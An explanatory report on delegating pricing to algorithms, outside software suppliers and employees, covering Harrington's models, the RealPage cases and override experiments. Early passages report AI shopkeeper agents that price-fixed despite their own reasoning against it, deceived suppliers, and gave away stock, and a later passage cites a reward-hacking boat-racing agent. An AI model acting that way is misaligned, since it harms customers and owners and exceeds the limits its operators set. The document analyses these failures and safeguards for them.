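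All of these businesses are small, and none belongs to an established retailer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. The company's AI-run shop in San Francisco had no customers when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The experiments are good evidence that these failures can happen, but they can't show how often they would happen at a large retailer.

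A firm can protect itself from an overgenerous agent without perfectly worded instructions. If the checkout software rejects any price below cost, no customer can talk the agent into one. The limit would also have to cover refunds, store credits and gifts, because the office shop gave more refunds and credits as its discounts fell. It would occasionally block a deal that helps the firm, such as free coffee for an influencer who brings in customers.

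A price floor doesn't stop an agent from fixing prices or deceiving suppliers. The firm could forbid both in the prompt, but Fable 5 returned to price-fixing after its own reasoning had ruled it out, so a written ban may not be reliable. Cutting off the agent's contact with competitors would be a stronger safeguard against cartels. Deception of suppliers is harder to prevent because the agent has to write to them to do its job, so someone would have to check what it tells them.

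The overgenerous agent benefits customers at the owner's expense. The ruthless one can leave customers with higher prices and unpaid refunds, and in a real market it could expose the owner to prosecution. It is also harder to catch, because an owner who looks only at the bank balance will soon notice an agent giving away stock, but might take Opus 4.6's record balance as a reason to let it run a larger shop.

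## Whose interests does pricing software from an outside supplier serve?

A firm that buys pricing software from another company takes on a new agent, the supplier, whose aims differ from the firm's. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) explains that a firm wants to sell more of its product at a higher price, while a software developer wants to sell more algorithms at a higher fee. The developer may also sell the same algorithm to the firm's competitors.

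Buying pricing software can still make sense, because a specialist supplier often has more data and expertise than its clients and can spread development costs over many of them. But how the supplier earns its money affects which prices it wants the software to charge.

### Designing an algorithm to sell

In Harrington's model, two firms sell similar products and demand varies. A firm without the supplier's algorithm has to charge the same price whatever the demand, while the algorithm adjusts the price as demand changes. The supplier announces the algorithm and a fixed fee, and the firms then decide at the same time whether to buy. A firm that buys the algorithm can't alter it.

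Harrington's numerical example shows why the supplier should not program high prices, even though richer clients can pay higher fees. Each firm sells *a* units, minus 1 for every dollar of its own price, plus 0.6 for every dollar of its rival's price. A unit costs $10 to make, and *a* is uniformly distributed between 80 and 120. With these numbers, the model gives the following average profits for a firm whose rival has bought the algorithm.

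| Average price the algorithm charges | Profit if the firm also buys (before the fee) | Profit if it doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| $130 (monopoly price) | $5,843 | $7,056 |
| $78.57 (competitive price) | $4,785 | $4,702 |

If the algorithm charged the monopoly price, a firm without it could charge $94, take many of its rival's customers and earn more than the rival. Neither firm would then want the algorithm, even for free. If the algorithm's average price is the competitive price, buying the algorithm is worth $83 to each firm, so the supplier can charge up to that much.

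The supplier therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level but makes the price respond to demand as strongly as a monopolist's would. The price ranges from about $54 when demand is weakest to $104 when it is strongest. If each firm had built its own algorithm, the range would have been about $64 to $93. A firm without the algorithm can't take advantage of the wider swings because it doesn't know when they happen.

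The supplier gains the most. Before the fee, its algorithm earns each firm about $15 more than algorithms the firms had designed themselves. But if the supplier can tailor its fee to this market, it will charge $83, leaving each firm with $4,702, the same as if neither had bought anything. Customers pay the same price on average, but they pay the most when they most want to buy. This costs them about $43 more per firm than if the firms had designed their own algorithms.

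The result that average prices don't rise holds only if demand varies enough. If *a* were always 100, the supplier would sell to only one firm and program a price of about $86. The other firm would respond by charging about $81, so both prices would be above the competitive level. This is the same commitment effect as in the strategic delegation models discussed earlier.

Harrington's algorithms also can't react to a rival's price, so the model leaves out the retaliation that makes collusion possible. And it has only one supplier, whereas real suppliers may compete.

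### When the supplier earns a share of sales

Harrington also assumes that the supplier charges a fixed fee. He rules out fees based on clients' profits because a supplier that took a share of both firms' profits would want the monopoly price, much as a cartel manager would.

In 2018, the CMA similarly suggested that a supplier might aim to maximise its clients' joint profit if its pay were a proportion of all their sales. The CMA would also want to know how much of the market uses the supplier, and whether the algorithm draws on non-public data from several competitors. Of the ways algorithms might lead to tacit coordination, it thought competitors' use of a common supplier posed the most immediate risk, because it doesn't require advanced technology. The supplier might coordinate its clients' prices unwittingly.

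However, a share of sales, unlike a share of profit, doesn't depend on costs. Suppose the two hotels from earlier, which have the same demand for rooms, both let a supplier set their rates in return for a percentage of their revenue.

| Cost of filling a room | Competitive rate | Rate that maximises joint revenue | Rate that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $36.67 | $50 | $52.50 |
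| $34 | $56 | $50 | $67 |

When a room costs $5 to fill, the supplier prefers a rate far above the competitive one and close to the monopoly rate. When it costs $34, the supplier prefers a rate below the competitive one, and both hotels lose money by following its advice. The supplier gains nothing when one client takes a guest from the other, so it has a reason to raise rates. It also has a reason to lower them, because the hotels, not the supplier, pay to clean the rooms. The CMA's concern therefore applies best where an extra sale costs the seller little, as with an apartment that would otherwise stand empty.

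A supplier that served only one of the hotels would have no reason to protect the other from competition. If a room costs the client $34 to provide and the rival charges $56, the client would earn the most profit by charging $56 too. A supplier that earned a percentage of the client's revenue would prefer that the client charge $39.

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, has a similar conflict of interest with its hosts. It offers them a tool that adjusts their nightly prices, and it earns a percentage of each booking. Suppose guests book an apartment on 50% of nights at $100 and on 70% of nights at $80. Each booked night costs the host $40 in cleaning, wear and trouble, and the platform takes 15%.

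| Nightly price | Platform's average income per night | Host's average profit per night |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| $80 | $8.40 | $19.60 |

The platform earns more at $80 and the host earns more at $100. This is the same problem as with the salesperson on a revenue commission, except that the agent now owns the software. Airbnb also collects fees from competing hosts, which gives it some reason not to want them to undercut each other. The figures in this example are invented, so they illustrate a conflict of interest but are not evidence that Airbnb designs its tool to exploit it. A lower recommended price may be good advice for a host who has been charging too much. The tool also lets hosts protect themselves by setting a minimum price that covers their costs.

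### Clients who can refuse a price

Many suppliers only recommend prices, and clients may prefer this. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found in an experiment that participants were more willing to adopt a pricing algorithm when they could override it.

*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) extends the outsourcing model to a market with many firms that can reject the supplier's recommendations. Harrington has a possible conflict of interest, because a defendant in litigation over this kind of software had retained him.

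Clients could sometimes earn more by rejecting the recommended price. Suppose every firm in the market uses the algorithm, with the same costs and demand as before. When demand is strongest, the algorithm recommends about $104, but a single firm could earn more that day by charging $96. When demand is weakest, it recommends about $54, but a single firm could earn more by charging $61. The supplier discourages clients from charging less or more than it recommends by threatening to stop serving any that do.

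That threat matters only to clients that care about future profit, so the supplier has to design the algorithm around their patience.

| Clients' discount factor | Range of recommended prices | Supplier's fee | Client's gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 to $93 | $68.03 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $59 to $98 | $74.91 | $3.79 |
| 0.9 | $55 to $102 | $81.50 | $1.61 |
| Close to 1 | $54 to $104 | $83.33 | Close to $0 |

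The average price stays at $78.57 throughout. If clients care only about today, the supplier can do no better than offer the algorithm they would have designed for themselves. If clients are very patient, it is easy to get them to follow the supplier's advice, so the supplier can use its preferred prices and charge clients almost the full value of those prices. If clients are moderately patient, the supplier has to leave them some of the gain to make them follow its advice.

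An employee who overrides a recommended price may be chasing a commission at the owner's expense. These results suggest that the employee may instead be correcting a price that suits the supplier's other clients better than it suits the owner. The owner can't tell which by only counting overrides.

### Can prices reveal an agreement between competitors?

In the models so far, each firm decides for itself whether to buy. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) compares this with a case in which competitors agree to adopt the same algorithm. Under such an agreement, the supplier doesn't have to worry that a firm will refuse to buy and then undercut the others, so it can maximise the adopters' profit, as a cartel would.

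This difference suggests a test. If firms adopt independently, the adopters' average price shouldn't depend on how many firms adopt. If they have an agreement, it should rise as more firms join, because fewer outsiders remain to undercut them. With the same costs and demand as in the earlier example, Harrington's formulas give these average prices.

| Share of firms that adopt | All firms, if adoption is independent | Adopters, if they have an agreement | Other firms, if adopters have an agreement |
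|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $78.57 | $84.78 | $79.17 |
| 50% | $78.57 | $93.84 | $81.27 |
| 75% | $78.57 | $107.59 | $85.63 |
| 100% | $78.57 | $130.00 | None |

Harrington recommends looking at the adopters' prices. Other firms' prices should also rise if there is an agreement, but those firms may take time to respond. Comparing adopters with non-adopters is less reliable, because low-cost firms might be more likely to adopt, and their low costs could hide the effect of an agreement.

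An investigator would need to know which firms adopted the software, when, and what they charged. The data would also have to cover a typical mix of strong and weak demand. If the data came only from a boom, adopters' prices would rise with adoption even without an agreement, because the algorithm responds more strongly to demand when more firms use it. And if high-cost firms adopted first, average prices could start high and then fall as others joined, which would hide an agreement.

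Harrington cites the German petrol study as proof that the test is workable, since margins in small markets rose only when every station adopted pricing software. But the algorithms there may have learned, without any agreement, not to undercut each other, and Harrington's model excludes algorithms that respond to rivals' prices. A positive result is therefore a good reason to investigate but not enough to prove an agreement.

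### RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight state attorneys general sued the company in August 2024 after a two-year investigation, as Williams reports in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage*. The government alleged that RealPage gathered non-public information from landlords and ran it through its software to align their prices, according to Mealey's *DOJ Files Proposed Judgment In Antitrust Row With Rental Market Software Company* (2025).

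RealPage claimed to have around 80% of the market for this kind of software in a presentation from 2019 or earlier, according to the government's amended complaint of January 2025, which Harrington and Ortner quote. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

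The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to let the software accept its recommendations automatically, and that it monitored leasing staff who departed from them. Staff still often set different prices. Landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, by RealPage's definition, which required the final price to be within 1% of the recommendation. But nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5%, and more than 85% were within 5%.

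The government took these wider figures as a sign of the software's influence. But 5% of a $2,000 rent is $100 a month, a sizeable discount. Some rents would also have been close to the recommended ones anyway, because both depended on the same local market. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that their model can't explain the pattern, since it predicts that clients will follow every recommendation.

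A landlord might welcome the monitoring, because a leasing agent who earns a bonus for each signed lease has a reason to offer low rents. A supplier that questions those discounts helps the landlord control its staff. But if the recommended rent is high partly because competing landlords use the same software, the agent's discount could be more profitable for that landlord, at least in the short run. Whether the monitoring served landlords or RealPage depends on what happened to profits after overrides, which acceptance rates don't measure.

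RealPage denies wrongdoing. It has also said that many owners used to set rents by simple rules of thumb, as Harrington notes, so its software might have raised their profits by improving their pricing without reducing competition. But when asked what role the software had played in rising rents, one RealPage executive replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," according to Sethi in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*. The remark is awkward for the defence, though people who sell software have a reason to exaggerate its effects.

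The best independent evidence on rents is mixed. Harrington quotes a 2023 study by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, which found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more than others in booms and lowered them more in busts. Harrington's outsourcing model predicts this pattern, but any software that tracked demand well would also produce it. The study also found that rents could rise for both adopters and non-adopters as more buildings in a market used such software. Under Harrington's test, this second pattern is a sign of an agreement. At the least, it is evidence that wider use of the software can raise rents for tenants, including those whose landlords never bought it.

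### How the RealPage cases ended

The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a judge in North Carolina approved it in 2026. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents. It also had to accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against landlords, as National Mortgage Professional reports in *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage's lawyer described the settlement as a way to avoid long litigation and welcomed the department's willingness to "bless the legality" of the company's product changes.

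The terms proposed in November 2025 still allowed RealPage to train its models on non-public data at least 12 months old. The CMA had warned in 2018 that sharing competitors' confidential data during training could be a problem even if the finished algorithm didn't use any. But old data is much less useful for predicting what a rival will charge next week, so the age limit removes at least part of that risk. Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that a group favouring stronger antitrust enforcement criticised the settlement, but the government told the court that it fully resolved the problem.

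Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and many landlords. In autumn 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny the allegations, and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

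State cases have continued. RealPage argued that its federal settlement left the states with nothing to pursue, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Some landlords have settled with states separately. LivCor, for example, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved the deal in June 2026 (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

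### Why buying the same software wasn't enough

Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, over pricing software that several competing hotels used. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that competitors' subscriptions to the same price-recommendation service did not establish the agreement that American antitrust law requires. In 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. According to Sethi, the ruling treated the hotels' conduct as "conscious parallelism", the legal term for tacit collusion.

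The government alleged that RealPage's software used confidential data from competing landlords, not just that the landlords used the same software. The settlements leave open whether a court would have found that using this data made the arrangement illegal.

Sethi thinks courts are drawing the line in the wrong place. The law tolerates ordinary tacit collusion partly because judges can't easily tell it from competition, and partly because they can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' public prices. Sethi argues that neither difficulty need apply to an algorithm, because experts can test it and a court can ban its harmful features while allowing the useful ones. For competitors with a common supplier, Sethi proposes checking whether average prices rise with the number of subscribers, as in Harrington's test. This test would help customers whether or not anyone had made an agreement.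 But it could make a firm liable because its competitors bought the same product, which the firm may not know about and can't prevent.

European law may be less forgiving of firms that follow a common supplier's rules. In *Eturas*, a 2016 case that Harrington discusses, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking site sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on their discounts. The European Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, reported it or rebutted the presumption in some other way, such as by regularly giving discounts above the cap. Harrington argues that a firm that knowingly pays for an algorithm designed to reduce competition is more to blame than an agency that only received a message. Under *Eturas*, a record of overriding the supplier's prices could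 help a firm defend itself, even though its managers may have treated those overrides as a failure of discipline.

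## What happens when employees can overrule the algorithm?

Many firms let employees override the price an algorithm has set or recommended. This lets the firm use information that employees have and the software lacks, but it also lets employees act on their own incentives again.

Take the earlier product that costs $60 to make, which 50% of customers buy at $100 and 70% at $80. The software quotes $100 and a salesperson cuts the price to $80. If the salesperson has learned that this customer will pay $80 and no more, the firm makes $20 it would otherwise have missed. If the salesperson knows nothing about this customer and just wants the revenue commission, the firm's expected profit falls from $20 to $14. The firm can't tell the two cases apart from the invoice, which shows $80 either way. It gains from allowing such overrides only if more than about 23% of them (6 in 26) come from salespeople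 who know the customer won't pay more than $80.

### An experiment with a collusive algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 300 people at two German laboratories each played the part of a firm with one competitor. Production cost nothing, prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm as long as it charged no more than 4. If both firms charged 4, the monopoly price, each earned 120 per round. Participants played five games against changing opponents, and after each round there was a 95% chance the game would continue.

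The researchers used a Q-learning algorithm that had learned to collude with other algorithms in training, and they switched off its learning before the experiment. It charged 4 in the first round and after any round in which both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1. A rival that undercut it by charging 3 earned 180 in that round but only 30 in the next, if it then charged 1 as well. This total of 210 was less than the 240 it would have earned over two rounds by staying at 4, so rivals had a good reason not to undercut. Participants practised against the algorithm and saw how it had performed in an earlier experiment.

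One group set all its own prices. Another could hand pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, but could not then intervene. A third could ask for the algorithm's recommendation and overrule it in any round. The market price in the table is the lower of the two firms' prices.

| Group | Average share using the algorithm | Market price in first game | Market price in last game |
|---|---|---|---|
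| Manual pricing | None | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendation with override | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Both groups used the algorithm less over time, though people who could overrule it continued to use it more than those who could not. By the last game, both groups with access to a collusive algorithm had lower prices than the group without one.

Under full delegation, two algorithms always kept the price at 4, but after the first game only about a quarter of markets had two algorithms. About half had one algorithm and one person. In 44 of 127 such markets, the person undercut the algorithm at 3, charged 1 in the next round so that the algorithm would return to 4, and then undercut it again. This earned the person an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 available from cooperating, and left the algorithm's user with 15. Users whose algorithm had been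 undercut this way had little reason to choose it again, even though it was the more profitable choice on average.

The researchers think these participants wanted to beat their opponents, since they had practised enough to know that undercutting didn't pay. But a seller who cared only about the current round would have set the same prices, because 3 is the most profitable reply to 4 and 1 is the most profitable reply to 1. The prices therefore don't show which motive the participants had.

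In the override group, participants often departed from the algorithm's recommendation in both directions. When it recommended 4, they followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game, and those who went lower undercut it by an average of 2.2. When it recommended 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time. A participant who tried to end a price war by raising the price alone prolonged it, because when one firm charged 4 and the other charged 1, the prices didn't match and the algorithm recommended 1 again. In some markets, it recommended 1 for as many as 21 rounds in a row. Meanwhile, the people who set prices manually gradually learned to cooperate.

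The experiment shows that people are reluctant to follow an algorithm and will take advantage of a rival's. It doesn't test what happens when an employee's interests differ from the firm's, because each participant acted as a whole firm and earned money according to its profit, with no commission or boss.

### Hotel managers who leave the price alone

Real managers may depart from a recommendation simply by ignoring it. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied about 14 months of prices at nine hotels that paid the same company for pricing advice. Their main analysis covers about two million daily observations of rooms whose price had matched the recommendation at the last change.

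The software changed its recommendations about once a week, but managers changed their prices only about once every five weeks. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. In the full data, which include prices that had already drifted from the recommendation, the average rate of exact copying was about 67%. Managers showed no general preference for prices higher or lower than the software recommended.

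When managers entered their own price, they moved it only about 72% as far as the software suggested. Garcia and colleagues explain this as a conflict over attention. The hotel and the supplier both want the hotel to make money, but reviewing prices takes the manager's time, not the supplier's. The supplier can therefore gain by exaggerating the recommended price changes to get the manager to act, and the manager learns to discount them. They estimate the exaggeration at about 20%, so if the best price rose by €10, the software would recommend a rise of about €12. They inferred this from managers' behavior because they couldn't examine the algorithm itself.

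Managers could have added a lot of information. The combined estimates for all nine hotels imply that the algorithm's information explains about 31% of the variation in the best price, and information available only to the manager the other 69%. (The paper says managers' information is at least five times as valuable as the algorithm's, but these estimates make it about 2.2 times.) Managers rarely had time to use what they could have known. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement recovered only 1–3% of the profit lost to mispricing, while full automation would have recovered 4–36%. About 80% of the benefit would have come from changing prices more often. These gains are estimates from the researchers' model, since no hotel in the study gave up its overrides.

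The hotels were small and family-run, so their managers probably had much the same interests as the owners. The managers' overrides are therefore better evidence of limited attention than of agency slack.

### Clothes retailers and the habit of marking down

At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, managers who overruled the software tended to set lower prices than it recommended. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a program that recommended markdowns for clearance sales. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed the recommendation 61% of the time, priced lower 23% of the time and higher 16%. In franchise countries, managers followed it 46% of the time and priced lower 39%.

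The managers seem to have overruled the software because they kept following an old rule, which was to mark down anything that wouldn't sell out before the sale ended. They overruled it more often when stock was selling slowly. Commission doesn't explain this, because the managers' pay was proportional to revenue, which the software also maximised. Revenue is a better proxy for profit than usual in a clearance sale, because the firm has already paid for the stock.

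Zara later added its revenue measure to the managers' screens, but this had no significant effect. When it also gave them a reference point for judging that number, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often. Their pay hadn't changed, so at least some of the earlier price cuts probably came from habit and from not understanding the software's goal.

A firm can measure how overrides affect profit by blocking some of them at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024) did this at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where software sets the prices and managers can lower but not raise them. The managers chose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm could set a different one in each.

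The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and only the overrides that Zalando's software ranked in the worse half by predicted effect on profit margins. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by an estimated 237%. In the second experiment, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Prices of the affected products rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the overrides that the software ranked in the better half reduced profit, so some managers were adding useful knowledge.

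Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which is short for seasonal clothes. A dress that doesn't sell in those two weeks may need a larger discount later, so the results may make blocking look better than it is.

### Distrust or self-interest?

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In 2015, the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In later work they found that people use an algorithm more if they can adjust its output, although their adjustments make the output less accurate. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* interprets its participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion because they were keen to have the algorithm's advice but then often rejected it.

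How much people change a forecast can also depend on trivial features of the tools they use. In *Hotel revenue-management forecasting* (2004), managers with a slow computer and no chart changed the computer's forecasts about half as much as managers with a fast computer and a chart.

An employee who distrusts the software is likely to override it more often after it makes a visible mistake, and may set prices higher or lower than it recommends. An employee who wants a commission is likely to change the price in whichever direction earns more, especially just before a deadline. The direction and timing of overrides are therefore better evidence of the employee's motive than the number of overrides.

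At one car-parts retailer, managers could overrule software that chose which parts to stock, though not what to charge for them. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers were no more likely to overrule it for independent stores than for stores the company owned. But 37% of their overrides for independent stores removed a part from the recommended stock, compared with 7% for company stores. The independent owners were more careful with cash and suspected that the software was a sales ploy. General distrust of algorithms can't easily explain why the same managers made different kinds of changes for different stores. They were probably giving in to the owners' wishes, and their stocking decisions got worse as a result.

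A firm could test how incentives affect prices by varying how it pays staff who can override the algorithm. It would randomly assign branches to pay commission on either revenue or margin, with rates set so that average pay is about the same. All branches would use the same software and limits. As at Zalando, the firm would also block a random share of overrides to measure their effect on profit.

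As in the earlier commission example, only the salespeople on the revenue commission would gain by discounting, so the explanations for an override lead to different predictions.

| Main reason for overrides | Difference between the two pay groups | Effect of overrides on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Little | Higher |
| Distrust of the software | Little | Usually lower |
| Private incentives | More price cuts with the revenue commission | Lower |

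Comparing commission with a fixed salary would be less informative, because pay can change how people use an algorithm even when nobody's interests conflict. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices, some with an algorithm's advice. Participants paid for performance spent longer on the task and relied more on the advice than those on fixed pay. Two earlier experiments, from 1986 and 1990, found that financial incentives made people rely on algorithms less. Comparing two commissions of similar size would avoid most of this problem.

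None of these field studies varied pay in this way, so how many real price overrides come from private incentives is unknown.

### How much override to allow

Full automation makes the most sense when employees know little that the software doesn't, or are too slow to use what they know. It also makes a pricing policy more credible to rivals, who can't hope that an impatient manager will abandon it. But it removes the person who might notice an error. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall that automatic pricing once set the price of a textbook at $23 million. In another case, software priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

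A firm can instead allow overrides within narrow limits. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies let the software make small price changes by itself and ask a person to approve larger ones. Like the discount limits discussed earlier, this doesn't remove an employee's motive to discount.

Zalando's results suggest a more selective limit that blocks only the overrides the software predicts will do badly. But the prediction comes from the firm's own algorithms, so the limit may block an employee who knows something the algorithms don't account for. The firm can check for this by letting a random sample of the blocked overrides go ahead.

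Firms can also let employees correct the software's inputs instead of its decisions. Two experiments on car parts hint that this could work better. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants who overruled a retailer's decision software reduced profitability by 5.77%, although they increased it for products whose sales were still growing. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants adjusted the forecasts that went into a stock-control algorithm, and profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation. The experiments differ in other ways, so they don't prove that correcting inputs is better.

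In pricing, a salesperson might enter a customer's cheaper offer from a rival into the software, which would decide whether to match it. A salesperson paid a commission on revenue would then have a reason to invent rival offers. The firm would need to require evidence of the offer, as some firms already do before approving a discount.

Reviewing overrides afterwards lets staff respond quickly to customers, but the reviewer has to know what the software's price would have earned. Acceptance rates like RealPage's don't show this, and neither does a single sale, because a good override can fail through bad luck. A few hundred overrides can reveal a pattern, such as one salesperson making unprofitable price cuts that cluster in the last week of the quarter, but by then the firm may already have paid that salesperson's bonus. If managers reprimand staff for every override that loses money, staff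 may stop correcting the software even when its price is obviously wrong.

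## How does setting an algorithm's objective differ from setting an employee's incentives?

An employer who reprimands staff for every override that loses money makes them bear the risk of bad luck. Employees dislike that risk, so an employer who ties their pay or careers closely to results has to pay them more to accept it, which isn't necessary with an algorithm.

### The cost of motivating a person

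*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out the standard model of this cost, and *Moral Hazard*, Georgiadis's lecture notes, derives it step by step. A salesperson's effort *a* adds *a* to the firm's profit, but profit also depends on luck, which has variance *v*. The firm can't see effort, so it pays a salary plus a share *b* of the profit.

Effort *a* costs the salesperson *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how quickly extra effort becomes tiring. The salesperson works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it pays, so *ca* = *b* and *a* = *b*/*c*. The share *b* also makes pay depend on luck, which adds a cost of *rb*²*v*/2 for a salesperson with risk aversion *r*.

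The firm has to cover both costs in the total pay, because otherwise the salesperson would work elsewhere. It therefore chooses *b* to maximise the value of the effort minus both costs:

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²*v*/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best commission rate:

*b* = 1 ÷ (1 + *rcv*)

If *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the best rate is one half. The table compares it with the two extremes.

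| Commission rate | Value of effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the firm could see effort and order the right amount, the net gain would be 0.5, so even the best commission loses half of the possible gain. The best rate is lower when the employee is more averse to risk, the work is more tiring, or the results depend more on luck.

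A flat commission isn't the best contract in this model. The economist James Mirrlees showed that a firm could get almost the full gain by paying a fixed wage and imposing a terrible punishment for extremely poor results, which a diligent worker would almost never produce. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. The cut-off for punishment would also encourage gaming, as a quota does.

The formula is better at explaining why incentives are costly than at predicting which workers get them. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, reports that firms seem to use stronger incentives where uncertainty is greater, the opposite of what the formula implies. He argues that firms in predictable settings tell workers what to do and monitor them, while firms in uncertain settings delegate more decisions.

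For an algorithm that maximises average profit, *r* is zero, and the formula gives a rate of 1. The firm can count the whole result in the program's reward without giving up any money, because the reward is only a number. The nearest equivalent for a person is to sell them the business, though few sales representatives could afford to buy the machine maker they work for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that an agent who pays a lump sum and keeps all the profit has every reason to make good decisions, but that this works only for someone who doesn't mind risk and can afford the price.

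An algorithm doesn't get tired. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. Luck still matters, though differently: the noisier the sales data, the longer a program takes to learn which price is better.

The effort problem can return when an outside supplier runs the agent, because the supplier pays for the computing. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a supplier that privately chooses which language model to use and how much text it may generate. Suppose a cheap model earns the client $100 and costs the supplier $1 to run, while a better one earns $110 and costs $3. A supplier that receives a share of the client's earnings will use the better model only if that share exceeds 20%, even though using it would leave the two $8 better off in total.

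### What the objective leaves out

A firm that can easily motivate its agent still has to decide what to reward. An ideal employment contract would specify the right action and payment in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. The reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list include failing to foresee a situation, needing too much effort to think it through, and having no way to verify afterwards what happened. They argue that the same limits apply to an AI system's reward, so that errors in it are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In their example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program circled the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race.

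People exploit badly chosen measures too. Wells Fargo, an American bank, pressed its branch managers to sell more products to each customer and measured their performance daily. Some opened accounts without customers' knowledge. According to Holmström, the accounts earned Wells Fargo about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned.

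But people usually consider more than the written terms of a job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker will walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

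The pricing equivalent might be bottled water during a flood. A store manager paid a commission on margin could triple the price but would probably expect angry customers, a call from head office and perhaps a fine. A Q-learning program whose reward is this week's margin will learn only that people are buying more water than usual at every price.

A language model trained on text about floods and profiteering may well avoid this mistake. Shahidi and colleagues argue that such models can make reasonable assumptions where instructions are incomplete. They attribute the remaining errors either to the owner's inability to fully express what they want or to the agent's misreading of what they did express. Better models should reduce misreading, but they can't recover a preference that the owner never conveyed.

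A model may also make assumptions its owner would not choose, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper did when it gave discounts too readily. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent inherits goals from different sources, some of which contradict each other. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

When an employer can't measure an important part of a job, the multitask result described earlier supports weak incentives or a plain salary, because salaried people usually do some of everything. This standard remedy doesn't carry over well to algorithms. A program with no reward has no basis for choosing one price over another, and halving every reward doesn't change which price is most rewarding. Only the relative weights matter, so the firm has to put some number on the part it can't measure, or limit what the program can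 do.

### Comparing the tools

Most of the tools a firm uses to manage employees have a counterpart for algorithms.

| For a person | For an algorithm | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Reward function | The firm needn't pay for effort or risk, but the program ignores anything the reward leaves out |
| Deferred pay | Discount factor | Patience costs nothing to set, but the program still needs data on later results |
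| Discount limit | Hard price bound | The program can't break the bound, even for a deal that would help the firm |
| Training | Fine-tuning or prompting | Changes are quick, but can have side effects |
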